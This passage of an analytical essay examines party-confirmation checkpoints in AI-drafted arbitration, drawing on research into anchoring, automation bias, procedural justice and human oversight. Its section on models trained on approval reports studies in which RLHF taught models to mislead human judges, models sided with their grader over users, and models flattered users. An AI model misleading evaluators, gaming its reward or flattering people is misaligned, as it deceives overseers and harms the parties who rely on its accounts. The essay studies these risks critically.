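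Hudec thought the interim reports had made rulings somewhat clearer, but he still wanted to abolish them and give the panels more time to write. One reason was that the winning side's press tended to get the interim report immediately, which made it harder for a panel to change its mind. The case description that parties confirm at a checkpoint is less exposed to this pressure because nobody has announced a winner yet. The WTO evidence is therefore a poor guide to what the parties' comments can achieve there, and is more relevant to a service that shows them a draft award.

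WTO members have also considered letting a government appeal a panel's assessment of the facts only if it had raised the objection at the comment stage, called interim review. The idea is listed in *Appeal/Review Proposals under Consideration in the WTO Dispute Settlement Reform Process* (2024). It would stop governments from saving their objections for the appeal. But a party that missed something when invited to comment would lose the chance to appeal it, and at an AI checkpoint that could be most parties.

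### When nobody forbids a second look

An early account can shape a decision even if it binds nobody. Pauwelyn and Pelc (2021) argue in *Who Guards the Guardians of the System?* that the WTO's permanent staff have more influence over rulings than the staff of any comparable tribunal. The staff write an initial "issues paper" for the adjudicators and later draft the ruling. The AI Arbitrator also does both jobs.

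Medical experiments better show how much an early text matters, because researchers can control what doctors see and when. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had clinicians diagnose written cases with a chatbot that gave its opinion either before or after they gave their own. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a chatbot's suggestions for three of six cases. In an older and larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI model.

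| Study | Participants | Accuracy in each condition | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 70 clinicians | AI first 85%; clinician first 82%; ordinary resources only 75% | 3 points between the two orders, not statistically significant |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Some wrong suggestions 73.3%; no wrong suggestions 84.9% | 14.0 points after adjustment |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Biased AI about 62%; no AI 73.0% | 11.3 points |

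Errors in the text did far more harm than changing the order. But Everett and colleagues' chatbot scored 90% on its own, so a clinician who copied its answers would have done well. Lock-in causes harm in the minority of cases where the first account is wrong, and averaging over mostly correct advice can hide that harm.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested the effect of order more directly, in a small study of 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was correct. Committing first seems to protect people from bad advice but also to make them reject some good advice.

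A true statement can also mislead if it comes first. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined the records of 108,019 American veterans with heart failure who came to an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lung. Doctors tested 13.2% of these patients for a clot. When the reason for the visit noted on arrival mentioned heart failure, which all the patients had, doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot, although clots turned out to be about as common in both groups. The study was observational, so the groups may have differed in ways the records don't show. A correct heading in an account of a case could divert an arbitrator in the same way.

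### Doctors, arbitrators and parties

None of these clinicians had endorsed the text they read or had a stake in it. They resemble the arbitrator more than the parties, since an arbitrator also has to judge from someone else's summary, usually in limited time.

Confirmation could make the effect stronger, because an arbitrator has less reason to doubt a text that two opponents have accepted. But the arbitrator also gets the parties' objections, whereas no one pointed out the chatbot's mistakes to the doctors. The medical results may therefore exaggerate lock-in where a party has objected and understate it where both have confirmed. Researchers could test the effect of confirmation by giving arbitrators the same flawed account and telling only half of them that the parties had confirmed it.

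The kidnapping film study described earlier is more relevant to the parties than the medical evidence, because volunteers who accepted altered answers often moved toward them when questioned again. But those volunteers gained nothing by remembering correctly, while an owner who could save $10,000 by abandoning a confirmed account has a strong reason to rethink it. That incentive helps less when a party doesn't notice that the account may be wrong.

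An arbitrator can guard against habit by reading the parties' original claims and noting the likely issues before opening the AI's account. The AI will probably follow the confirmed headings too when it drafts the award, but it is easier to reset than a person. The service can give a fresh copy of the model the original papers without the account, then compare the issues it lists with those in the account, though this check has the same weakness as the rival accounts described earlier.

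### A contract that may not exist

Suppose the roofer and the owner both confirm "late payment" as the main issue. The roofer wants $40,000 for the work plus $3,600 in interest, which is six months at the 1.5% monthly rate in the roofer's written quote. This example leaves out the leaks for now.

A week later the owner finds an email sent to the roofer before the work began: "The price is fine if you add a ten-year warranty. Please confirm." The roofer never replied but started work. Depending on the local law, the two may have made a contract that includes the warranty, or no contract at all. Without a contract, the roofer could probably still claim the reasonable value of the work, but not the interest. If that value is $33,000, the owner would owe $10,600 less.

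A payment can only be late if a contract set the due date, so confirming lateness as the issue makes it easy to miss the possibility that there was no contract. An arbitrator deciding that issue might read the email as a remark about warranties and not consider it further.

The arbitrator would not necessarily lose the power to decide the case. Under the ICC's rules, arbitrators can decide a dispute even if the main contract never existed, as long as the agreement to arbitrate is valid. Parties to an AI Arbitrator case agree to the process separately when they file, so the arbitrator should usually keep that power too.

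What happens to the email depends on the reopening rule.

| Rule | What happens to the email | What the rule protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: no change except to prevent manifest injustice | The arbitrator probably excludes it, because the owner wrote it and could have filed it | The roofer's preparation and the timetable | An award of $43,600 under a contract that may not exist |
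| Good cause | The owner explains the delay, and the roofer can reply | Late corrections that could change the result | Arguments about what counts as good cause, which favor parties with lawyers |
| Free reopening | The arbitrator adds the issue when the owner asks | The accuracy of the award | Repeated delays, and less reason to read the account carefully the first time |

Tennessee Courts' *Rules of Civil Procedure* include a good-cause rule, which allows changes to a final pretrial order "only for good cause shown". The weakness of such rules is that people disagree about what counts as good cause. Gorsuch and Moritz viewed the same late request very differently. WTO members met a similar difficulty when they discussed adding interim review to appeals, according to official minutes quoted in the blog post *Interim Review* (2015). One suggestion was to define what governments could raise,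 so that they would not reargue the whole case. The reply was that governments might then spend their time arguing about whether they were rearguing it.

A service can reduce these arguments by asking why the email was missing. If the owner filed it and the AI left it out of the account, the system made the mistake, and the owner should not need an excuse for failing to spot it. If the owner had the email and held it back as a surprise, the arbitrator has good reason to refuse to consider it. If only the roofer still had a copy, a strict rule would reward the roofer for hiding it.

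The decision to reopen should also depend on the amount at stake. If the email has a 30% chance of changing the result, excluding it gives $3,180 to the wrong side on average (0.3 × $10,600). Reopening is therefore worthwhile if it costs the two sides $1,000 in total, but it would be a waste at that price for a disputed $500 item.

If the parties confirm an account within weeks of filing, requiring good cause to change it seems the best default. Correcting anything in papers already in the file that the AI misread or omitted should not require good cause. The arbitrator should also be able to add an issue after asking both sides about it.

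The AI Arbitrator's rules seem to contain no test for reopening the narrative, and the five business days allowed for the award leave little time to apply a generous one. Without a pause or an extension, the arbitrator may have to either ignore the email or decide on it without a proper reply from the roofer. After the award, the owner could ask only for clerical corrections, which would not cover a mistaken finding that a contract existed.

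## Being heard, and being steered into agreement

Designers expect checkpoints to correct mistakes and also to make people more willing to accept a loss, because the system first states their case back to them. In a podcast, the American Arbitration Association's president, Bridget McCormack, describes how the AI Arbitrator sets out each party's claims, evidence and legal arguments, then asks, "Did I get that right?" In McKinsey's interview *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, she says, citing scholarship, that parties who feel heard are "far more likely to accept an unfavorable outcome". A second podcast summary, the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, adds that traditional systems cannot match this at high volume. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a similar claim about giving people reasons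 when a government decision goes against them.

Most research on being heard compares people who had a say with people who had none. Parties to an AI Arbitrator case already have a say because they file evidence and argument. The checkpoint adds a restatement of what they filed, and the classic experiments did not test whether a restatement makes people feel more heard than filing alone does.

### Experiments on having a say

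The research began in the early 1970s with John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. They distinguished control over the process, meaning the presentation of evidence, from control over the outcome. According to Bobocel and Gosse's *Procedural Justice*, people in Thibaut and Walker's simulated disputes preferred procedures that let them present their own evidence, and thought these procedures fairer, even when someone else alone decided the verdict.

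In one of these experiments, reported in *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, Lind, Kurtz and colleagues (1980) led 111 male students to believe they were accused of wrongdoing they knew they had not committed. Some had an adversary trial, in which each side presents its own case, and others had a nonadversary trial. The researchers then gave each student a verdict of innocent or guilty. Bobocel and Gosse list this among the studies in which control over the process made a procedure seem fairer, even though a third party controlled the verdict.

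Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted to present evidence because it helped them get a fair result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* by giving some people a say that could not affect the result. They set a work goal for each of 179 students. Some students gave their opinion before the researchers set the goal, some gave it only afterwards, and some never gave it. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

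Inviting people to speak can also backfire when what they say has little influence. In experiments on unfair pay published in 1979, Robert Folger, the psychologist who named this kind of participation "voice", and his colleagues found that having a say generally made people more satisfied. But it stopped helping, and could even make them less satisfied, when they learned that a peer also thought the result was unfair. A later study by Avery and Quiñones, which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, separated having the chance to speak from actually speaking. It found that speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people thought what they said had little influence.

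These results suggest that a party who clicks "Confirm" and one who writes three pages of objections may react quite differently to the same award. The party who only confirmed loses nothing if nobody reads the comments, but the one who wrote objections has put in work and will look for a reply. The AI Arbitrator's rules don't require the award to include one. A lawyer who tells the client that the award is wrong could have the same effect as the peer in Folger's experiments.

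Researchers have also found that fair procedures improve people's opinion of an institution more than their satisfaction with their own result. McCormack's claim covers both acceptance of the outcome and trust in the system. The evidence is stronger for trust, so the service may gain more from the checkpoint than the losing party does.

### AI judges with and without a hearing

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether having a say still matters when an algorithm decides. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about John, who wanted a camera refund, bail or a lighter sentence. John always lost. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. When an algorithm decided, John's hearing consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the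 experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

These changes are small on the 1-to-7 scale participants used to rate fairness. A hearing raised the algorithm's fairness rating about as much as the human judge's. Participants rated an algorithm with both a hearing and understandable reasoning nearly as fair as a human judge, but only when the judge offered neither.

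The camera story is closest to the AI Arbitrator because it involved arbitration over $2,500. In that story, a hearing raised the rating by 0.46, although the difference from the other stories was not statistically significant. But the participants only read about John's loss and did not suffer one themselves. The story also said that a hearing let the decision-maker judge John's credibility and emotions, so some people may have valued the hearing as a source of extra evidence.

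The researchers also estimated why people thought the algorithm was less fair. Its perceived inaccuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and its perceived lack of thoroughness for 27%. Doubts about whether John had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. If those estimates are right, a detailed account of the case could make an AI seem fairer mainly by looking thorough, and an error such as a misfiled photograph would do little to change that.

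Other features of a decision process also affect how fair it seems. Henning and Langenbach studied 4,250 people's views of public decisions in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap* and found that giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 264 people in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* and found that full automation lowered perceived fairness. They suggest that combining a human with an AI may preserve trust.

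Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely scrutinised it. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. A party's confirmation could have the same effect, and the AI Arbitrator combines human review with party confirmation.

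### Why satisfied parties are weak evidence

If being asked to comment makes people more satisfied even when it changes nothing, their satisfaction cannot show that a checkpoint catches mistakes. Suppose 50% of losing parties call an award fair when there is no checkpoint, 65% when there is a sham checkpoint whose comments nobody reads, and 68% when there is a real one. A service that compared only the real checkpoint with no checkpoint would report a gain of 18 points, although only three of those points depend on anyone reading the comments.

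These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones in mock disputes with planted mistakes. They would randomly assign people to no checkpoint, a real one, or a sham one where nobody reads their comments, then record how fair the award seemed to them and whether it was right. Afterwards, they would need to tell participants that some comments had gone unread. Using a sham checkpoint in live cases would be indefensible, so a service would have to measure corrections directly.

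Satisfaction can even fall as accuracy rises. The roofer will be happier with an account that says the crew replaced 40 boards than with one that gives the true figure of 30. The timing of a survey also matters, because parties who have just read a fluent summary of their own argument have not yet lost. A survey at that point would mostly measure relief at being understood.

Acceptance can also hide mistakes. In the roofing dispute, the two errors in the account cost the owner $6,000. An owner who feels heard is more likely to pay without complaint. The service then records a quick payment and no challenge, just as it would if the award were correct.

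### Whether being heard has value of its own

Defenders of checkpoints can reply that acceptance and dignity matter even if they don't improve accuracy. A losing party who accepts the award saves both sides the cost of a court fight over payment, and the two businesses may be able to work together again. Asking people also treats them as participants with their own stories rather than as cases to process.

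*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) offers some support for this reply. The researchers asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each, every time between two AI hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified people, and what an applicant could do about it. The researchers reasoned that if people want an appeal only to fix mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are common.

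Offering human review after a rejection made job seekers more likely to choose a system, by 15.6 percentage points on average, and this effect barely changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the likelihood by 28.5 points. Job seekers therefore valued both, and they valued an appeal roughly half as much as that drop in errors.

One explanation is that people value an appeal as a mark of respect. Another is that they like the sound of an appeal and don't work out how often they would need it. The descriptions gave no information about how well the review worked, and nobody in the experiment lost a real job. The study shows that people want a way to respond, but not that they would be content with an ineffective one.

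The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges are an attempt to make people feel fairness, and that the feeling doesn't last in practice because the machines compute without deliberating. The experiments so far count against the broadest form of this objection, since people rated an algorithm's hearing as an improvement. But the hearing in the story they rated was genuine. The objection is much stronger against a service that invites comments and ignores them.

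If the benefit of being heard disappears once people learn that they can't change the result, it came from deceiving them. Some of the benefit may remain. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, the students who spoke too late to affect the decision still valued speaking, though less than those who might have influenced it. But to rely on this benefit honestly, a service would have to tell parties that their comments would not affect the award, and few parties would then pay a lawyer to write any.

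Even a sincere feeling of being heard would not make up for the owner losing $6,000. Acceptance is worth having when the award is right, but when it is wrong, the person who accepts it loses money that the opponent keeps, and the service avoids a complaint. A service should therefore report acceptance separately from accuracy.

### Steering by the institution

The institution that runs a checkpoint chooses the question, the buttons and what happens if the party does nothing. It also usually benefits from agreement, because an objection takes staff time and a confirmed account is useful if someone later challenges the award. It can influence people without meaning to. "Did I get that right?" is friendly but invites a yes, and a nervous party may feel rude saying no. "What is missing or in the wrong place?" implies that there is something to find.

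Defaults can influence parties more than wording does. The AI Arbitrator's filing form once defaulted to a binding award. A confirmation page could similarly treat an untouched evidence map as approved, or put "Confirm all" on the first screen and the comment box three screens later.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how much such designs matter in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* by offering Americans a dubious data protection service through screens that made refusal more or less awkward. Mild pressure more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive pressure nearly quadrupled it. People with less education were more susceptible to mild pressure. The participants were accepting a product, not confirming an account, and had no lawyer or opponent. But parties without lawyers might respond similarly, and they are also the least likely to spot a mistake.

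An institution could also show each party a different text. The roofer might read that "the owner withheld payment for completed work", while the owner reads that "the owner withheld payment after reporting leaks". Both would probably confirm, and the record would show agreement even though they had confirmed different accounts. A designer might cause this without meaning to mislead anyone, by tailoring the account to each reader.

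### Steering by a party

A party can use a correction to argue its case, as the roofer did when editing the summary of the flashing invoice. In a subtler edit that kept every statement true, the roofer could ask the AI to move the storm to the top of the timeline, add two weather reports and describe the flashing only once. The arbitrator would then read about the weather several times before reaching the leak.

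AI makes this kind of advocacy easy, since a party can ask a chatbot for thirty polished corrections in a few minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Models were more persuasive when their answers contained more information, and the methods that made them most persuasive also made them less accurate. An arbitrator knows more about construction than most people know about a random political issue, and can check the case file. But the arbitrator has only five business days for the award, and thirty well-written corrections could take attention away from the one that matters.

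Parties may also try to influence the AI itself through the documents they submit.

A rule can limit advocacy by allowing only corrections at the checkpoint and leaving arguments to the party's submissions. The distinction between the two won't always be clear. For example, the owner's request to move the photograph corrects the evidence map and also makes the owner's best argument. The opponent should therefore see every proposed change, including edits to a summary of one side's own papers.

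### Models trained on approval

Developers train many language models partly by having people compare or score answers, then making the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. This works well when raters can recognize a good answer, but when they can't, it may favor answers that merely look good.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for such training. People had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. People approved 65% of the wrong answers to questions about a long text, up from 41% before training, and 48% of the wrong answers on programming tasks, up from 30%. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence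 and to write programs that were harder to check.

The models were small by current standards, and the people judging them had no personal knowledge of the answers. Parties do have such knowledge, but they find it hard to notice when an account uses evidence selectively, since each quotation may be genuine.

A service could create the same problem by using confirmations as a training signal. Suppose a precise account has a 30% chance of drawing an objection from each party, and a vague one has a 10% chance. If the parties respond independently, both confirm the precise account 49% of the time (0.7²) and the vague one 81% of the time (0.9²). Training on joint confirmation would therefore favor the vague account. For example, both parties would readily confirm "The parties disagree about the flashing," but that statement would be of little use to an arbitrator.

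*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) provides evidence that models can learn to serve whoever grades them. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. If a service trained its model on the parties' confirmations, those confirmations would become the grade, and the model might put getting them ahead of the accuracy the service wanted.

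Flattery is a related danger because people tend to like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

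This may be the most worrying result for a dispute service. The AI Arbitrator first shows each party a summary of that party's own submissions, and a flattering summary would be easy to confirm. The roofer and the owner could both leave that stage more confident of winning, less willing to settle and more likely to be shocked by the award. The good feeling that designers hope for would then make it harder for the loser to accept the outcome.

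People can also adopt the opinions in a text that an AI helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favored one side, which changed both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a later survey. A party who edits an AI's summary is in a similar position, though people's minds are probably harder to change about their own roof than about social media.

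None of these studies involved asking parties to confirm an AI's account of their dispute. Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest because people had to approve or reject a text.

| Study | What people did | Did they approve a text as correct? | Was it about their own case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Judged a model's answers | Yes | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Read or discussed advice about a conflict | No | For some participants |
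| Hackenburg and colleagues | Discussed politics with a model | No | No |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote an essay with an AI's suggestions | No, but they could accept its wording | No |
| Højmark and colleagues | Nothing; the researchers tested models | No | No |

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to show both sides the same text, so the system can't get both to confirm by telling each side what it wants to hear. Some human investigators already send both sides an identical draft. There seems to be no experiment on whether this reduces steering by an AI, and it wouldn't prevent wording vague enough to suit everyone.

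Putting the source passage beside each claim makes invented facts easier to catch. If the account states that the owner "admitted" the storm caused the leak, the email beside it will show only that the storm may have lifted the flashing. But the system also chooses the passage, and could quote "the flashing looked loose" while cutting the words about the storm, so the passage should open in the full document. A link still can't reveal evidence that the account leaves out, and in the test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues described earlier, people who had evidence links caught no more wrong answers than people without them.

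A separate AI system could write the strongest opposing account. A system told to argue for the owner would be more likely to look for proof that the roofer caused the leak, and so to notice the photograph placed under the wrong heading. One told to argue for the roofer would be more likely to bring up the storm. This directly addresses omissions, the mistakes that the other two safeguards handle worst.

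Researchers have tested a similar idea, called debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue over questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time when two people argued for different answers, and 74% of the time when they heard only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. An account written by a single AI is more like hearing only one person.

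In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the experiment partly tested the value of source passages. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the right answer, whereas in the political experiments, where nobody argued back, greater persuasiveness came with less accuracy. An equally capable opponent may be a better protection than trying to make one system sound neutral.

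The judges in these experiments chose between two answers, one of them correct, whereas an arbitrator may find that both the roofer and the storm contributed to the leak. The judges were also outsiders, so the results are better evidence about helping the arbitrator than about helping the parties. Two AI systems arguing from the same papers would still have no information about the ten boards the crew sent back.

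A service can also remove the incentive to produce agreeable accounts by never basing a model's training or a supplier's pay on how often parties confirm them. It could instead reward accuracy, as measured by the independent reviews of closed cases suggested earlier. It could also test different wordings of its confirmation request in practice disputes and keep the one that led people to find the most mistakes without making more false corrections, even if it drew the fewest confirmations.

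## Human sign-off alone compared with sign-off after party confirmation

Most safeguards against an AI's mistakes depend on human sign-off. An arbitration in Quebec shows that sign-off can fail completely as a check, and that asking the parties first might not have helped.

### An award based on cases that did not exist

Centre de Santé Osman provides housing for adults who need care. It claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for 23 months when it had places available but received no payment. The contract required written notice of any dispute within 90 days. Osman's association, ARIHQ, sent the notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

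The award supported this conclusion with one article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, 2026).

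Without direct proof or an expert witness, the judge inferred from the citations that the arbitrator had used AI, on the balance of probabilities. According to the ruling, as translated by Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux in *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (2026), the arbitrator had "delegated his authority and abdicated his role in reviewing the outcome". The judge held that the parties were entitled to the arbitrator's own reasoning, because parties choose an arbitrator partly for that person's experience and knowledge.

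The judgment also quotes an appeal court's remark that people often discover a first impression is wrong when they try to write reasons for it. This is a problem for any service in which a human approves an AI's draft, because the approver never has to write the reasons.

The dismissal may have been correct. The same judge rejected Osman's argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful, noting that Quebec's appeal court had upheld a similar 120-day notice rule for building contractors. The arbitrator's view therefore had real authority behind it, but the judge still set the award aside because of how the arbitrator had produced it. The judge thought that a closer check of the cases might have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

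The ruling doesn't forbid AI drafting, and an award with a few false citations could still stand if the citations mattered little. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* says this is apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. It adds that the Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, so courts elsewhere may follow the ruling. American courts may be harder to persuade. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to set aside an award under federal arbitration law.

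Parties who use the AI Arbitrator have agreed that an AI will write the draft, so they could not object on that ground alone. But they have also agreed that a human will review it, so an arbitrator who signed without reading it would depart from the agreed procedure much as the arbitrator in Quebec did.

### Whether the parties would have caught it

A party-confirmation checkpoint would probably have missed the invented cases. The account would have listed the dates, the C$1.2 million claim and the question of whether the 90-day limit was lawful, and both sides could have confirmed it all. The invented cases came later, in the arbitrator's own analysis. The judge noted that the award's other citations were in the sections summarising the parties' positions, and identified no problem with them. So the parties would have checked the part of the award that seems to have been sound.

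Showing the parties a draft award would have worked better, because the losing side's lawyers would have looked up the cases. A simpler option is to send both sides a list of the authorities the draft relies on, without its reasoning or result. A lawyer can check five citations in a few minutes. The parties might guess from the list who is winning, for example if it includes three cases that uphold strict deadlines and the claimant filed late, but it would reveal far less than a full draft. Software can also check that each citation exists, though it is less reliable at judging whether a real case supports the point.

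*LaPaglia v. Valve* involves a kind of error that parties are better placed to notice. John LaPaglia, a customer of the games platform Steam, lost an arbitration against its owner, Valve, in January 2025. He asked a federal court to cancel the award, partly because he believed AI had written it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes his complaint that the award's facts section mentioned horror elements in the children's game Roblox and a cloud gaming partnership between Sony and Microsoft, although nobody had presented evidence of either. His evidence that AI wrote the award was weak. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT, which answered that the wording of the Roblox paragraph suggested AI.

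If an account of the case included statements like these, both sides could recognise them as additions, because each knows what it filed. But only LaPaglia would have had a reason to object. The statements described Valve's rivals as busy and inventive, which would have helped Valve defend itself against the claim that it had too little competition.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the request on 9 December 2025 because the case did not meet the requirement of more than $75,000 in dispute, so the court never reached the question about AI. Valve had told the court that a state court in Washington confirmed the award that June. There seems to be no later ruling. The same threshold would usually keep the loser of a $25,000 AI Arbitrator case out of federal court, leaving only a state court to decide whether the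 human review had been genuine.

### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

Court cases show individual failures but not how often reviewers miss mistakes. Medical experiments give a better idea of the rate, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

The 44 physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, described earlier, had 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were also free to ignore the chatbot, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Even so, physicians whose chatbot gave wrong advice in three of the six cases got the leading diagnosis right 18.3 percentage points less often than the others, after adjustment. If their accuracy didn't fall in the three cases with sound advice, the drop in the three flawed cases was about twice as large, at 37 points.

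Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then see an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%). An arbitrator who starts from an AI's draft would probably do worse, because these physicians had committed to their own answers before seeing the AI's.

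A person who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it, so agreement alone doesn't show automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 simulated consultations. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases after adjustment. Doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%, presumably because the cases were misleading. The difference was not statistically significant, and at least one author is affiliated with the AI's maker.

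Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating only 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%, compared with about 80% for both groups when the suggestions were correct.

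Results from ordinary practice may be less alarming. In a randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that doctors did not copy the reports wholesale. But the comparison pooled all the reports, so it provides little evidence about what doctors did with the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

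### Discriminatory advice and denials in seconds

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, according to the European Commission. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

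An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024) gives a different impression, reporting that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts can be true if the professionals seldom followed either system. In that case they didn't follow AI advice blindly, but they still didn't distinguish good advice from bad, so their agreement didn't show that the advice was sound.

Party confirmation would hardly help with this problem. A job applicant can check that the account lists her qualifications correctly, but she can't see that the system marks women down, because that pattern shows up only across many applications and she sees only her own.

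Some reviewers spend too little time on each case to notice errors. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by a computer system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that the system was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment and helped it pay doctors faster.

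Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the people who signed could not have caught a mistake that could only be found by reading it. A patient who received the insurer's account before sign-off might have noticed that it listed the wrong reason for a test.

### Rules that require a human reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 of these policies. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and argued that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who signs, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

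Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argue that oversight sometimes works, citing child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. They want the law to require tests of human oversight. But in their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice, which supports Green's pessimism. Both sides want evidence that a reviewer catches mistakes before anyone relies on the reviewer, and they differ mainly on how often they expect to find it.

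Another reply is that AI can improve the reasons people receive. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* argues that officials could use AI to justify decisions more clearly than they would unaided, but also warns about lazy decision-makers. The reply works only if someone checks that the clearer reasons are the actual reasons for the decision.

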